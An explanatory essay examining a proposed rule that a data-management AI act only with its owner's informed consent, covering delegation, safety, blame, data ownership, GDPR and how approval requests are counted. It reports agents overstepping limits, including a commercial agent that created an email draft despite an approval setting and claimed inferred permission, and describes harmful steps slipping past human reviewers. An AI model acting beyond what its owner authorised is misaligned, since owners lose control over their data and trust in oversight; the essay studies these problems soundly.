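# Informed consent and human approval for every decision of a data-management AI

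## The rule and the data manager it was written for

A data-management AI is an AI agent that stores, organises, changes, shares, retrieves and deletes data on someone's behalf. In *Next Data Paradigm* (2025), Roman Lukyanenko of the University of Virginia's McIntire School of Commerce proposed one that would manage all of a person's or organisation's data. His rule was that the AI may make no decision without the data owner's informed consent. He posted the proposal on the platform Qeios on 10 April 2025 as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review.

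Lukyanenko states the rule in one sentence of the paper, where he introduces the System Owner, his name for the person, team or designated proxy who owns the data. He writes that "no decision can be made without informed consent" from the owner. In the same sentence he gives the owner full control over the data at all times and requires that the AI keep the owner "fully informed" of "any decision made". Informed consent means, roughly, a voluntary authorisation by a competent person who has received and understood the facts that matter.

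Lukyanenko wants an AI to manage data because he thinks people can no longer do it well. Someone planning a trip has flight details in an email, the hotel booking in a cloud drive and sightseeing notes in a phone app, and has to pull them together by hand. Companies have the same trouble with customer records. He cites an estimate that 80% of the time in analytics projects is spent managing data. He attributes the problem to complexity that exceeds human capabilities, since people create data faster than they can organise it.

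The rule is hard to reconcile with that diagnosis. If owners cannot keep up with their own data, requiring them to approve every decision about it gives them back much of the work the AI was going to take over.

### Agents, tool calls and approval requests

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. According to *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), such a model becomes an agent when it goes beyond answering questions to perceive and interact with an environment, keep a memory, plan, and call external tools.

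Suppose a woman asks an agent to clear the duplicate photographs out of a folder called Holidays. The agent's model can only write text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and its inputs. Its first call names a function that lists files and gives the folder's name as the input. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, runs the function and returns the list of files to the model as new text. The model writes another call to compare the files, and the result shows that 212 of them are exact copies of others. It then writes a call to delete those 212 files.

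The software could run the deletion at once, as it ran the listing, or it could hold the call and show the woman an approval request, such as "Delete 212 files from Holidays?", with buttons to allow or refuse it. If she allows it, the software deletes the files. If she refuses, the software tells the model, which can propose something else or stop. Her click on "allow" is an approval, but whether it is also informed consent depends on what she knew when she clicked, for instance whether she knew that some of the 212 copies were in an album she shares with her sister.

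Agents that handle data already exist, though current ones are more modest than what Lukyanenko describes. *Data Agents: Levels, State of the Art, and Open Problems* (February 2026) ranks them by autonomy from L0 to L5. It labels the most advanced systems "Proto-L3", meaning that they try to run varied data tasks from start to finish under supervision. Proactive agents (L4) are still a research goal. By September, *Data Agents: Agentic Data Systems* (2026) had proposed a system with "proactive adaptation" among its components, together with an agent for data analytics and one for data science. Lukyanenko reports no prototype. His data manager would reorganise, back up and move files on its own initiative, which probably puts it nearer to L4 than to the supervised systems.

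### The AI Data Executive, part by part

Lukyanenko bases his system, the AI Data Executive (AIDE), on three values. One, "Human first", is that the system exists to serve people and must never treat them merely as instruments, a principle he takes from Kant. Another ranks safety, reliability, sustainability and transparency above performance. The third is that data owners should have full control over their data, including the power to grant and revoke access to it, modify it and delete it.

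Lukyanenko's consent rule goes further than the value of full control he stated earlier, though he presents it as a reminder of that value. As he first words it, the value protects owners against third parties and outside organisations that would dictate how their data is used without consent. The rule applies the same protection against the owner's own AI, and he gives no separate argument for that step.

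Lukyanenko concedes "the impossibility of full transparency" in systems that use deep neural networks, the kind of model behind current AI, whose inner workings people can inspect only in part. An owner can still learn what such a system did, but being "fully informed" of a decision would seem to include knowing the reasons for it, and those may not be available to anyone.

Data passes between the owner's devices and the storage through a Universal Data Exchange, a hub that translates everything into one format. Owners can use an AI-driven interface that adapts to the person and the task, build a fixed interface of their own, or write code that the system runs exactly as written.

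In the AI layer behind the exchange, a General Manager assigns tasks to specialised agents, monitors their progress, changes their priorities and resolves conflicts between their outputs. The text describes a Storage Agent, which cleans, merges and classifies data, and a Security Agent, which looks for corrupted data and unauthorised access. Lukyanenko's architecture diagram shows a slightly different set (an Interface Manager, a Storage Manager and an Integration Manager), so the division of labour looks provisional.

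The System Guardian is one of two guardrails alongside this layer. It monitors the rest of AIDE on the owner's behalf and does not manage data itself. It consists mostly of hard-coded rules, with a small learning component for situations the rules do not cover. In Lukyanenko's example, the AI is about to pass private information to an external system without the owner's explicit consent, and the Guardian stops the action and alerts the owner. This is the only place in the design where a component checks for consent before an action is taken.

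The other guardrail is Direct Access, a channel from the owner to the stored data that bypasses the AI. Owners can use it to look at the raw data and check what the AI has told them. The AI and the Guardian can observe what passes through the channel, but unchangeable rules prevent them from interfering with it.

At the bottom is the storage layer, with three containers:

- The Original Container keeps the data as it arrived. Nothing may alter it, although the system may compress it in ways that lose no information.
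- The Optimized Data Container holds the cleaned and restructured version, the one that the AI works with.
- The Data Controller Container holds data about the data: access logs, a record of each transformation, and past versions, so that the owner can go back to an earlier state after an error.

Keeping the original data untouched matters a good deal for the consent rule because it reduces the harm from a bad decision. If the Storage Agent cleans a table badly, the owner still has the original. This helps less when data has already gone to someone else, or when a colleague could not open a file on the day she needed it.

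### What the AI does without asking

Lukyanenko writes directly after the rule that "the rest of the architecture implements these ideals," but much of it describes an AI that acts on its own judgement.

The clearest case is file permissions, which AIDE would adjust according to its understanding of people's roles and behaviour. If an employee in the finance department tries to open sensitive personnel files, Lukyanenko says, the AI could flag the attempt or "restrict access automatically". Unlike a flag, which leaves the decision with the owner, an automatic restriction is a decision about who may see the owner's data. In Lukyanenko's own account of full control, that power belongs to the owner.

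AIDE would also move rarely used files to cheaper storage. It would back up files according to their importance and how often people use them, and keep copies of critical files in several geographic locations. In this design, the AI judges which files are important.

The Storage Agent makes less visible choices. It continuously updates the optimised data, using techniques that include imputation, which means filling in a missing value with an estimate. It also merges records from different sources and resolves conflicts between them. If two databases give different addresses for the same customer, the agent picks one, and later answers to the owner's questions depend on that choice. The original records survive, but an owner who does not know about the conflict has no reason to check them.

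The Guardian learns owners' patterns by observing what they do through Direct Access. It can later carry out those patterns itself "in a semi-automatic manner", which saves the owner effort. So the component that protects the owner from the AI's unauthorised acts would also perform acts that it has inferred from the owner's past behaviour. Lukyanenko does not explain what "semi-automatic" means. The Guardian might propose the act and wait for approval, or it might equally act on its own and let the owner step in.

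Lukyanenko does not define informed consent either. He uses the phrase only once more, in a passing remark about fairness in scientific research and consumer surveys, and borrows nothing from those fields. He also does not explain how AIDE would obtain consent. No component is designed to ask the owner a question and record the answer, and he does not say what the owner would see or what would happen if the owner did not reply.

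In his section on challenges, he recommends under privacy that AIDE require "explicit user consent before processing or storing sensitive information". This advice would be redundant if the consent rule already covered every decision. Perhaps he means that sensitive data requires explicit consent and that implied consent is enough for the rest. That would reconcile the two passages, but he doesn't say so, and implied consent is much weaker than "fully informed" consent.

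### A strict and a loose reading

On the strict reading, the AI must ask before each act. Lukyanenko's wording supports this reading, since "no decision" has no exceptions and "can be made" suggests that the system should be unable to proceed without consent. The trouble is that the owner would have to answer too many requests. If an agent sorts 50,000 files one at a time and the owner spends five seconds on each request, approving the sorting alone would take about 69 hours. An agent that updates its data continuously would never finish asking.

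On the loose reading, the owner authorises whole classes of acts through standing rules, and the AI acts within them without asking again. Some of Lukyanenko's phrasing suggests this reading. He mentions output that depends on "the rules set up by the System Owner", and devices that the owner has authorised to receive defined information. The clause about being informed "of any decision made" also supports the loose reading, though only weakly. An owner who has authorised a class of acts in advance would still need to hear about the individual ones afterwards, whereas on the strict reading the owner already knows about each decision from having consented to it. But the clause may simply be there for emphasis.

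The two readings would produce quite different systems, as some of AIDE's own tasks show:

| Task in the design | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Moving rarely used files to cheaper storage | A request before each move | One authorisation, such as "move anything I have not opened for a year" |
| Restricting an employee's access to personnel files | A request before the restriction takes effect | A rule about which departments may open which files |
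| Filling in missing values | A request for each estimate | Authorisation of a method, for the optimised copy only |
| Repeating a pattern learned from the owner | A request at each repetition | One authorisation of the pattern |

The loose reading keeps AIDE useful but makes the owner's consent less informed. An owner who agrees to "move anything I have not opened for a year" may not be thinking of the tax records that an auditor will want next week. Someone who defends the loose reading has to show that knowing the class of files is enough for informed consent, while someone who defends the strict reading has to show that an owner facing thousands of requests would still be making decisions.

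Lukyanenko's sentence describes a system in which no decision can happen without consent, which is stricter than obtaining consent as far as is practical. The rule could also be read as an aim rather than a constraint, since he speaks of "ideals" and says that any architecture should realize the founding values "as best as possible". This may be why he sees no conflict between the rule and the automatic features.

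Lukyanenko does not choose between the readings, and the other versions of the paper do not clarify which he meant. He deposited a copy in the University of Virginia's repository two days after the Qeios posting. Its file name ends in "V3", but the rule has the same wording. The rule is also unchanged in his Russian translation, *Искусственный интеллект для управления всеми человеческими данными* (2025), which the server preprints.ru labels a preprint. Sciety, a website that gathers evaluations of preprints, shows none for *Next Data Paradigm*, though reviews on Qeios's own site might not appear there.

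## Why the owner's consent is required, and who the owner is

Lukyanenko does not argue for applying his value of full control to the owner's own AI. Three considerations could support that step: the owner's authority over the data, safety, and the need for someone to answer for what the AI did.

### The argument from authority

This argument is the closest to Lukyanenko's own values. Its premises are:

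- The data belong to the owner, so the owner has the right to decide what happens to them.
- Others respect a right to decide only if its holder agrees to each use.
- An AI that moves, changes, shares or deletes data is using them.

The AI therefore needs the owner's agreement to every such act. This argument does not assume that the AI is careless or less able than the owner, so it would still hold if AI agents stopped making mistakes. Similarly, someone who tidies a colleague's desk without asking has overstepped, even if the colleague finds everything faster afterwards.

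The premise about "each use" is difficult to defend, because people control their affairs through others all the time. A client does not approve every letter her lawyer writes, and a company's system administrator restores backups without asking the board. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent sorts her correspondence, drafts routine replies and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Reviewing every item would defeat the purpose of having the agent. The paper also cites the management writer Drucker, who held that managers delegating a complex task set goals and limits beforehand and assess the result afterwards, without intervening in between.

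*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats delegation to an AI agent as an exercise of the user's autonomy. If that is right, requiring the owner to approve every act, whether or not she wants to, would restrict the autonomy it is meant to protect.

A defender of the consent rule can reply that delegating to a person is different from delegating to an AI. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and can correct him if he is wrong. The subordinate has also learned a good deal about the organisation from training and working there. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no such background and that talking to it may not change how it behaves. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds that the legal definition of agency requires both parties to agree. The principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and subject to her control,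 and the agent has to agree too, which software cannot do.

This reply shows that an owner should delegate to an AI more cautiously and on more explicit terms, but not that she has to approve each act. Baum and colleagues themselves conclude that she should set out rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect what the agent did and revise those terms.

A weaker premise survives the objection, namely that each use must fall within something the owner has authorised. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on people who let software use their online accounts, requires that the authorisation be revocable and limited in scope, and that the software represent the account holder without replacing her. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, an agent that exceeds its scope wrongs the person it acts for. Lawyers work under a similar arrangement.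 They write letters without asking the client but ordinarily need the client's agreement to settle the case. The argument from authority therefore supports the loose reading of Lukyanenko's rule, provided the AI stops and asks when an act falls outside its instructions.

### The argument from safety

Here the owner's agreement matters because it works as a check:

- A data-management AI will sometimes propose a harmful act by mistake.
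- A person who has to agree to the act first will recognise the mistake.
- Having recognised it, the person will refuse, and the refusal will stop the act.

The argument holds only to the extent that people recognise mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 acts a month and 1% of them are harmful. A reviewer who recognises 90% of the harmful acts lets 10 through, while one who recognises 20% lets 80 through, even though both have answered 10,000 requests. In general, if the agent proposes *N* acts, a share *e* of them are harmful, and the reviewer recognises a share *c* of those, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) harmful acts go ahead. When *c* is zero, the consent rule prevents no harm, however strictly the software enforces it. It may even cause harm if the owner gives the agent wider access or keeps fewer backups because she believes someone is checking.

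Two sources give reason to expect *c* to be well below 1. Baum and colleagues write that monitoring is the part of a supervisor's job that is hardest to do well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts held in Valencia in March 2026, calls explicit consent for every decision a naive response that is "likely to fail". It cites cookie banners, which have led to habit rather than informed consent. This second claim rests on expert judgement and an analogy rather than on measurements of people supervising agents.

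Jenkins and colleagues also say that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. The woman who reads "Delete 212 files from Holidays?" can refuse and has the authority to decide, but the message gives her almost none of the information she needs.

An imperfect check is often better than none when requests are few and the possible harm is permanent. If an agent asks three times a week, each time before it erases the only copy of some data or sends data to an outsider, the owner loses a few minutes and might prevent a serious loss, even if she recognises only half the mistakes. But asking her about thousands of harmless acts would take a lot of her attention and prevent little harm.

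The argument also does not explain why the reviewer should be the owner. A database administrator may catch more mistakes than the owner, and so may a simple program that confirms that a backup exists before anything is deleted. If safety were the only reason for the rule, it should require approval from whichever person or program checks most reliably.

### The argument from responsibility

Someone who accepts everything so far might still want a named person behind each act. The reasoning is as follows:

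- When an agent destroys or leaks data, someone has to answer for it.
- The AI cannot answer for it in any way that would do justice to the people harmed.
- A person who approved the act can fairly be the one who answers.

So a person should approve each act. But that approval may not make it fair to blame them for the result. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the blame protects the technology at the expense of its nearest human operator.

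One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging, and the control room's designers had left out the indicator the operators needed.

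Another of her examples is closer to an approval request. In 2015 Tesla proposed that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver approved the change by using the turn signal. The software would choose the manoeuvre, but after a crash it would be easy to point out that the driver had authorised it.

Similar patterns may be appearing with AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient should not have, and a nurse who is blamed because her job was to catch the error. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that people who supervise or authorise an AI's decisions can face liability claims, and casts doubt on whether they can review agents that make hundreds of decisions across a network.

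Elish's evidence has limits. She studies how the press and official reports, mainly in the United States, assigned blame, and does not cover legal liability. Her cases illustrate a pattern but do not show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software caused massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians largely escaped blame. Elish points out that they had little means of knowing that anything was wrong, and that the accidents became public only after investigators had blamed the manufacturer. The first point counts against the consent rule, because an approval log records that the owner knew, or at least was asked, and so removes a defence that the technicians had.

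Baum and colleagues offer a way to hold a person answerable for an agent's actions even when she did not control all of them. Under what they call strict moral answerability, the person who sets the terms for an agent owes others an account of what it did even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. For example, an owner who gave an agent access to the only copy of an archive can explain why she did so, though she cannot be expected to explain why the agent misread a folder name.

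This is a good answer to Elish's worry, but it does little to support the consent rule, since the owner would be just as answerable if she had never approved anything. It also covers only the owner's share of responsibility, and the people who designed the agent or its approval screen are answerable too. The argument from responsibility does support requiring that, for any approval people later rely on, the approver had the information and the practical freedom to refuse.

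### Whether anyone can own data

Only the argument from authority requires that the person who agrees be the owner. That argument depends on data being something a person can own, and lawyers disagree about whether it is.

*Data Property* (Grimmelmann and Mulligan, 2023) begins with Kyle Goodwin, a sports videographer who kept backups of his footage on the file-sharing site MegaUpload. In January 2012 the US authorities had the site's servers disconnected, at about the time Goodwin's own hard drive crashed. He could not get his videos back, and nobody had a legal duty to return them. His copyright did not help him, because copyright covers copying and distribution but gives no right against deletion.

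American courts disagree on whether deleting someone's data violates that person's property rights. New York's highest court accepted in 2007 that a person can sue for the taking or destruction of purely electronic records, and courts in Arkansas and Massachusetts have taken a similar view. Courts in Tennessee and Georgia have rejected it, as have federal courts applying the law of Texas and Wisconsin. Grimmelmann and Mulligan propose settling the question with a limited property right. A person would possess data by controlling at least one copy, and the law would protect them against losing the data or the use of it. This right would not restrict what others do with their own copies.

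Determann (2019), in *No One Owns Data*, argues that existing laws deliberately avoid property rights in data and that creating such rights would be more likely to stifle free speech and science than to improve privacy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ownership or rights* traces part of the dispute to an American tendency to treat personal data as property and a European tradition that starts from self-determination and dignity. Hummel, Braun and Dabrock think the legal objection misses the point of claims to own data, which they read as demands for a fairer share of resources and for recognition of the people the data describe. Such demands can be justified even if the law does not treat data as property.

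The consent rule can apply even if data is not property. It requires someone with the right to direct the AI's use of the data, and people often have similar rights over things they do not own, as a tenant does over a rented flat. But the word "owner" then no longer identifies that person. If two people have a claim to the same files, or if the files are about somebody else, the rule needs an additional way to determine whose consent is required.

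### Joint owners and absent ones

Lukyanenko's System Owner can be a team, but he gives no rule for settling disagreements within it. He comes closest when he says that departments and employees may each have their own AIDE, but he leaves the problem of coordinating these AIDEs to research on systems with many AI agents. That research may help agents avoid conflicting commands, but it does not determine whose wishes should prevail.

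A brother and sister share a family archive of 40,000 scanned photographs and letters, and the AI proposes to delete the letters from their parents' divorce. The sister says yes and the brother says no. If one yes is enough, the AI deletes the letters despite his objection. If both have to agree, each has a veto, which favours whoever wants to leave things as they are. The AI cannot settle the matter by following the sibling who uses it more, because that would itself be a decision about the archive that only one of them had agreed to.

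If the joint owners disagree about deletion, the AI can give each of them a complete copy, which is rarely possible with physical property. On Grimmelmann and Mulligan's account, each then possesses the data, so she can delete her copy of the letters without depriving him of his. Copying doesn't help with disclosure, because if she wants to publish the letters, his having a copy doesn't protect anything he cares about. A sensible rule for joint owners might therefore require both to agree before anything leaves the archive or the AI erases a last copy, and let either of them decide the rest. Jenkins and colleagues say that agents acting for several parties will need protocols for group consent and negotiation.

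An owner who has died or lost capacity can no longer give informed consent, which requires a competent person. On the strict reading, the AI would then have to stop altogether, and could not even move the owner's files off a failing disk.

Lukyanenko's definition includes "designated proxies", which is a partial answer, but he does not say who chooses the proxy if the owner never did, or whether the owner's choice still holds after she loses capacity. In common-law countries, an ordinary power of attorney generally lapses when the person who gave it loses capacity, unless its terms provide otherwise. It ends at death, when an executor takes over the estate. Even a properly appointed proxy needs a standard for making decisions, because an owner's earlier wishes can conflict with their present interests. For example, a man with dementia may once have asked his daughter to burn his diaries but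 now enjoy hearing her read them.

AIDE's Guardian component learns the owner's habits and could go on filing and deleting as she did, but this would not make it an adequate proxy for her. Even an accurate prediction that she would have agreed is not her agreement, and her habits came from circumstances that have ended.

The law can create an agency relationship in narrow circumstances, such as emergencies, that does not depend on the principal's consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions this doctrine, called agency of necessity. By analogy, an AI could copy an unreachable owner's data off a failing disk, a step she could later undo, but could not reorganise her archive while she was away.

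### The owner's consent and the data subject's consent

With a firm's personnel files, even a clear yes from the right person may not be enough. Suppose the agent proposes to delete the files of everyone who left before 2020, and the head of personnel approves on the firm's behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* distinguishes actual authority, which the firm gives her, from ostensible authority, which exists when the firm's words or conduct have led a third party to reasonably rely on her having authority. If an outside company runs the AI and the firm has left her in charge of the account, her approval may legally bind the firm even though the firm has not in fact consented, because its directors had told her not to delete anything.

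The files also describe people, whom the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, is meant to protect. It defines a "data subject" as the identifiable person the information is about, a "controller" as whoever determines why and how the data are processed, and a "processor" as whoever processes them on the controller's behalf. It does not define an owner. The firm is the controller here, and a company that runs the AI for it would normally be a processor.

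Consent in the GDPR always means the data subject's consent. It is a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of that person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The owner's consent in Lukyanenko's sense is something else:

| | Owner's consent | Data subject's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | Whoever directs the AI, or a proxy | The person the data describe |
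| In the personnel case | The firm, through its head of personnel | Each former employee |
| What it does | Authorises the AI to act for the firm | Provides one possible legal ground for the processing |

Erasure counts as processing under the GDPR, and processing is lawful only if at least one of six grounds applies. These are the data subject's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation on the controller, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests that the data subject's own interests or rights do not override. Approval by the head of personnel is not among them. Deleting the files may be lawful if the firm has one of these grounds, but her approval cannot make it lawful if the firm has none or if another law requires the firm to keep the files.

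The owner's consent is required because people can give up only what belongs to them, a reason that doesn't depend on the wording of one statute. When the firm agrees to let the AI delete files, it gives up its own right to complain about the deletion, but not a former employee's claim to a record that proves her years of service or the state's requirement that certain records exist.

The employees' consent would not always be enough either. Under the GDPR, consent is not freely given if a person cannot refuse without detriment, and it is not a valid ground for processing where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. The regulation's main example is the imbalance between a person and a public authority, but many employees are probably in a similar position with their employers. An employee may also have no right to have her file erased, since the right to erasure does not apply where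 a legal obligation requires the processing, according to the British text of the law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

Some people have no right of consent under these rules. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity. That exemption probably applies to the brother and sister's archive, so an aunt whose letters are in it could not use the regulation against them. She may still have good reason to object if an agent sends her letters to a cousin, and the siblings' agreement does not settle her objection. The European Union's parallel regulation for its own institutions is not meant to apply to the data of deceased persons.

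The owner's power to refuse also has limits. The GDPR forbids a controller from keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than its purposes require. If the firm no longer needs the old files, the law may require their deletion whether or not the head of personnel agrees. An AI that followed the consent rule strictly would keep them until she agreed, and the firm, as controller, would be responsible for the delay.

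## What counts as one decision

The agent that clears duplicates from the Holidays folder needs three tool calls to delete 212 files. That could count as one decision, three, or 212, and the consent rule would require the owner to agree to each one. Lukyanenko applies his rule to "any decision" without saying what counts as one decision.

If the owner does not define what counts as one decision, the software will. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set Anthropic's chatbot Claude to "Needs approval", but it still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A draft is probably harmless, but the user had chosen a setting that seemed to cover it, and the system applied a narrower standard for what needs consent.

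### Four possible units

The smallest unit is the single operation, meaning one command or tool call. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production systems and found that 15 pause for approval, most of them before each command or call. The owner sees the text of the command, or sometimes only "Allow this action?" She can check that a command names the right folder, but she can't see what it is for or how it fits with earlier commands. A single instruction to a coding agent, such as "refactor the authentication module", can also trigger dozens of requests.

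A larger unit is a change of state that the owner could care about, meaning a difference before and after in which files exist, what they contain, where the copies are or who can open them. Moving a folder to another disk may take three operations (copy, verify, delete the original) but is one change. A single delete command in a synchronised folder can make two changes if it removes files from her laptop and from her sister's. She would see something like "Holidays will be on the external disk and no longer on this laptop". She would not see the method, or any change that the designer assumed she wouldn't care about.

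That assumption can go wrong when a design moves to a new setting. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents for scientific computing that need approval for actions that change something, except edits inside the user's workflow and data directories. Writes elsewhere in the home directory always need approval, because changing the agent's own configuration could alter what it is permitted to do. The exception is reasonable for a scientist who wants quick help with project files. It would be wrong for a data-management AI, because the data directories are what the owner wants to control.

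An owner can also approve a plan, a list of steps towards a goal, before the agent starts. The coding agent Devin has a checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. The owner sees the steps together, so she can tell, for example, that a deletion in step four depends on a backup in step two. But she doesn't see what happens when a step fails. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that shares a user's address with a restaurant to book a table, but the booking fails. The agent then gets her a table at another restaurant, but the first one still has her address.

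Long agent tasks often run to 30 steps, so some designs put checkpoints inside the plan. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first studied eight people, seven of whom disliked checking only at the end. One said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". In the main experiment, 39 of 48 participants preferred intermediate checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them. But these checkpoints cover steps the agent has already taken, so they suit work it can redo and come too late for a permanent deletion or a disclosure.

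The coarsest unit is the standing rule, which the loose reading relies on. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. An owner who sets such a rule sees the class of actions and perhaps an example or two. She doesn't see the individual cases unless she chose "ask", and she doesn't see anything that no category covers.

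Yan's participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. People who approved each action answered 18 requests, and people who had set rules answered 10.9 on average. Most of the drop came from five actions that fell outside the categories and ran without a request. The rules participants had set removed only about two requests per person. None of the five actions went beyond the assigned task, so running them without approval did no harm in the experiment, but a real owner could not count on that.

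### Hard cases

Lukyanenko leaves backups to the AI, which could easily skip a file that the owner values. If the disk then fails, the owner loses the file because of a choice the AI made. Software that asks for approval before each operation would not ask about this choice, because skipping a backup is not an operation. It does not change the state of the data either.

At any moment there are countless things an AI is not doing, and nobody can consent to all of them. An omission seems to count as a decision only if the owner had reason to expect the act. A rule such as "back up everything in Accounts every night" creates that expectation. Suppose there is no rule, and the AI ranks 50,000 files and backs up the top 20,000. The choice that matters is the cut-off, so the AI could ask the owner about that, and the owner could look at the files just below it.

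A batch raises the opposite problem. An owner who approves each operation makes one decision if an agent deletes 9,000 duplicates with one command, but 9,000 decisions if it deletes the same duplicates with separate commands. How often she has to consent should not depend on how the model writes its commands, which is probably the best reason not to count each operation as one decision.

Counting changes of state doesn't by itself give the number of decisions either, because the owner might think of the duplicates as one mess or as 9,000 photographs. A workable test is whether she might want to answer differently for some of them. If 8,940 have an identical copy in the same folder and the other 60 are in an album she shares with her sister, the AI needs to ask her about each group separately.

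Timing is harder to account for. Moving last year's invoices to slower, cheaper storage takes the same operations and leaves the same final state on any night, but the owner would object if it happened the night before an audit. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the same authorisation may carry different weight today than it did yesterday. Lukyanenko's Storage Agent could update the optimised data continuously or in batches, which affects whether a report at four o'clock uses that day's figures. A plan can include a date, and a rule can exclude the end of the month. Approval of a single operation usually has neither, which matters little if the software runs the operation at once. But if the owner approves an operation on Monday and it waits in a queue until Friday, the approval is based on information that is four days old.

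Reading a file changes nothing in storage, so designers tend to exempt it from approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both file reading and web searches as low-risk actions that an agent can take without asking, and the agents in *PegasusAI Studio* read logs and documentation freely. This exemption is sensible for logs but less so for a bank statement. If the model runs on a company's servers, reading the statement also sends its contents there.

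Yan's classification handles reads of private data better because it records the type of action and the sensitivity of the data separately, so reading a bank record counts as a read of sensitive financial data. Both reads of private data in the experiment were overreach, and a system that exempts all reads would have run them without requiring approval. Treating each change of state as a decision would also cover such reads if "state" includes who has seen the data. But agents read constantly, so blocking access to certain folders is probably more practical than requiring approval for each sensitive file.

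The last case is a harmless step that completes a harmful series. An AI moves a firm's contracts to archive storage in March. In April it deletes the copies on the office computer, because the archive has them. In May it proposes to close the archive account, which nobody has used for weeks. An owner who approves operations would see only "Close unused storage account?" *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls a violation "cumulative" when a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A request that described the change of state ("this erases the last copy of 340 contracts") would reveal the problem if the software kept track of the copies. Approving plans would help only if all three steps belonged to one plan, which is unlikely over three months. A rule against erasing last copies would also work,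 but it needs the same tracking.

No unit handles all five cases. The change of state fits the purpose of the consent rule best, because it matches the control over access, content and deletion that Lukyanenko wants owners to have. An owner applying the rule would probably have to count changes of state and set separate rules for omissions, timing and most reads.

### Three hundred decisions a day

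Suppose a small firm's data manager makes 300 decisions a day that change something, each a single operation such as renaming a file or merging two customer records. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer a bare approval request and 33.2 seconds to answer a fuller one that also showed the original instruction and the consequence of the action. At those rates, 300 bare requests would take about 1.4 hours to answer, and 300 fuller ones would take about 2.8 hours, which is more than a third of an eight-hour day.

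Suppose the 300 operations make up 60 changes the owner could care about, and these changes belong to 12 plans. Suppose also that if the owner sets rules instead, six cases a day fall outside them and come to her as requests.

| Unit | Requests a day | Time at 16.3 seconds each | Time at 33.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operation | 300 | 1.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Change of state | 60 | 16 minutes | 33 minutes |
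| Plan | 12 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Rule, with exceptions | 6 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |

These figures are illustrative. The 300 decisions and the groupings are assumptions, and the times come from 80 volunteers who each judged only 12 prepared requests, half of them malicious. Multiplying the median time by the number of decisions also tends to understate the total, because a few very slow answers add more time than the quick ones save.

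The table also makes the coarser units look less demanding than they are, since a plan takes longer to read than a request to rename a file. But each plan here covers 25 operations, so the owner could study one for almost seven minutes before spending more time than she would on 25 bare requests. The last row leaves out the time spent writing and revising the rules. In Yan's experiment, participants with rules answered fewer requests, but their total time was not reliably lower once it included setting the rules.

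### The cookie-banner objection

Jenkins and colleagues object that consent for every decision would fail as cookie banners did, and evidence from before the GDPR supports them. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that users had become used to dialogs that force them to agree before they can continue. One might have expected people who had sought out a privacy tool to read more carefully than most. Polite requests and button texts that presented the decision as voluntary did reduce the number of people who consented.

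Cookie banners are an imperfect analogy for a data-management AI's approval requests. A website usually profits when a visitor consents to tracking, whereas the AI is supposed to work for the person it asks. But refusing the AI stops work that the person wants done, while refusing cookies often has no drawback the visitor can see. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many requests, is also more likely with the AI, at 300 requests a day.

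The best reply is that the objection depends on treating each decision as small. The consent rule covers every decision but does not set how large a decision can be, so an owner can approve fewer, larger decisions without giving up the rule. In the example, 12 plans would cover the same 300 operations, and 12 requests are few enough to read. Large reductions seem achievable in practice. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its coding agent, Claude Code, made 84% fewer requests when it could run commands without approval inside a sandbox, which limits what the commands can affect. The same reduction would bring 300 requests down to 48.

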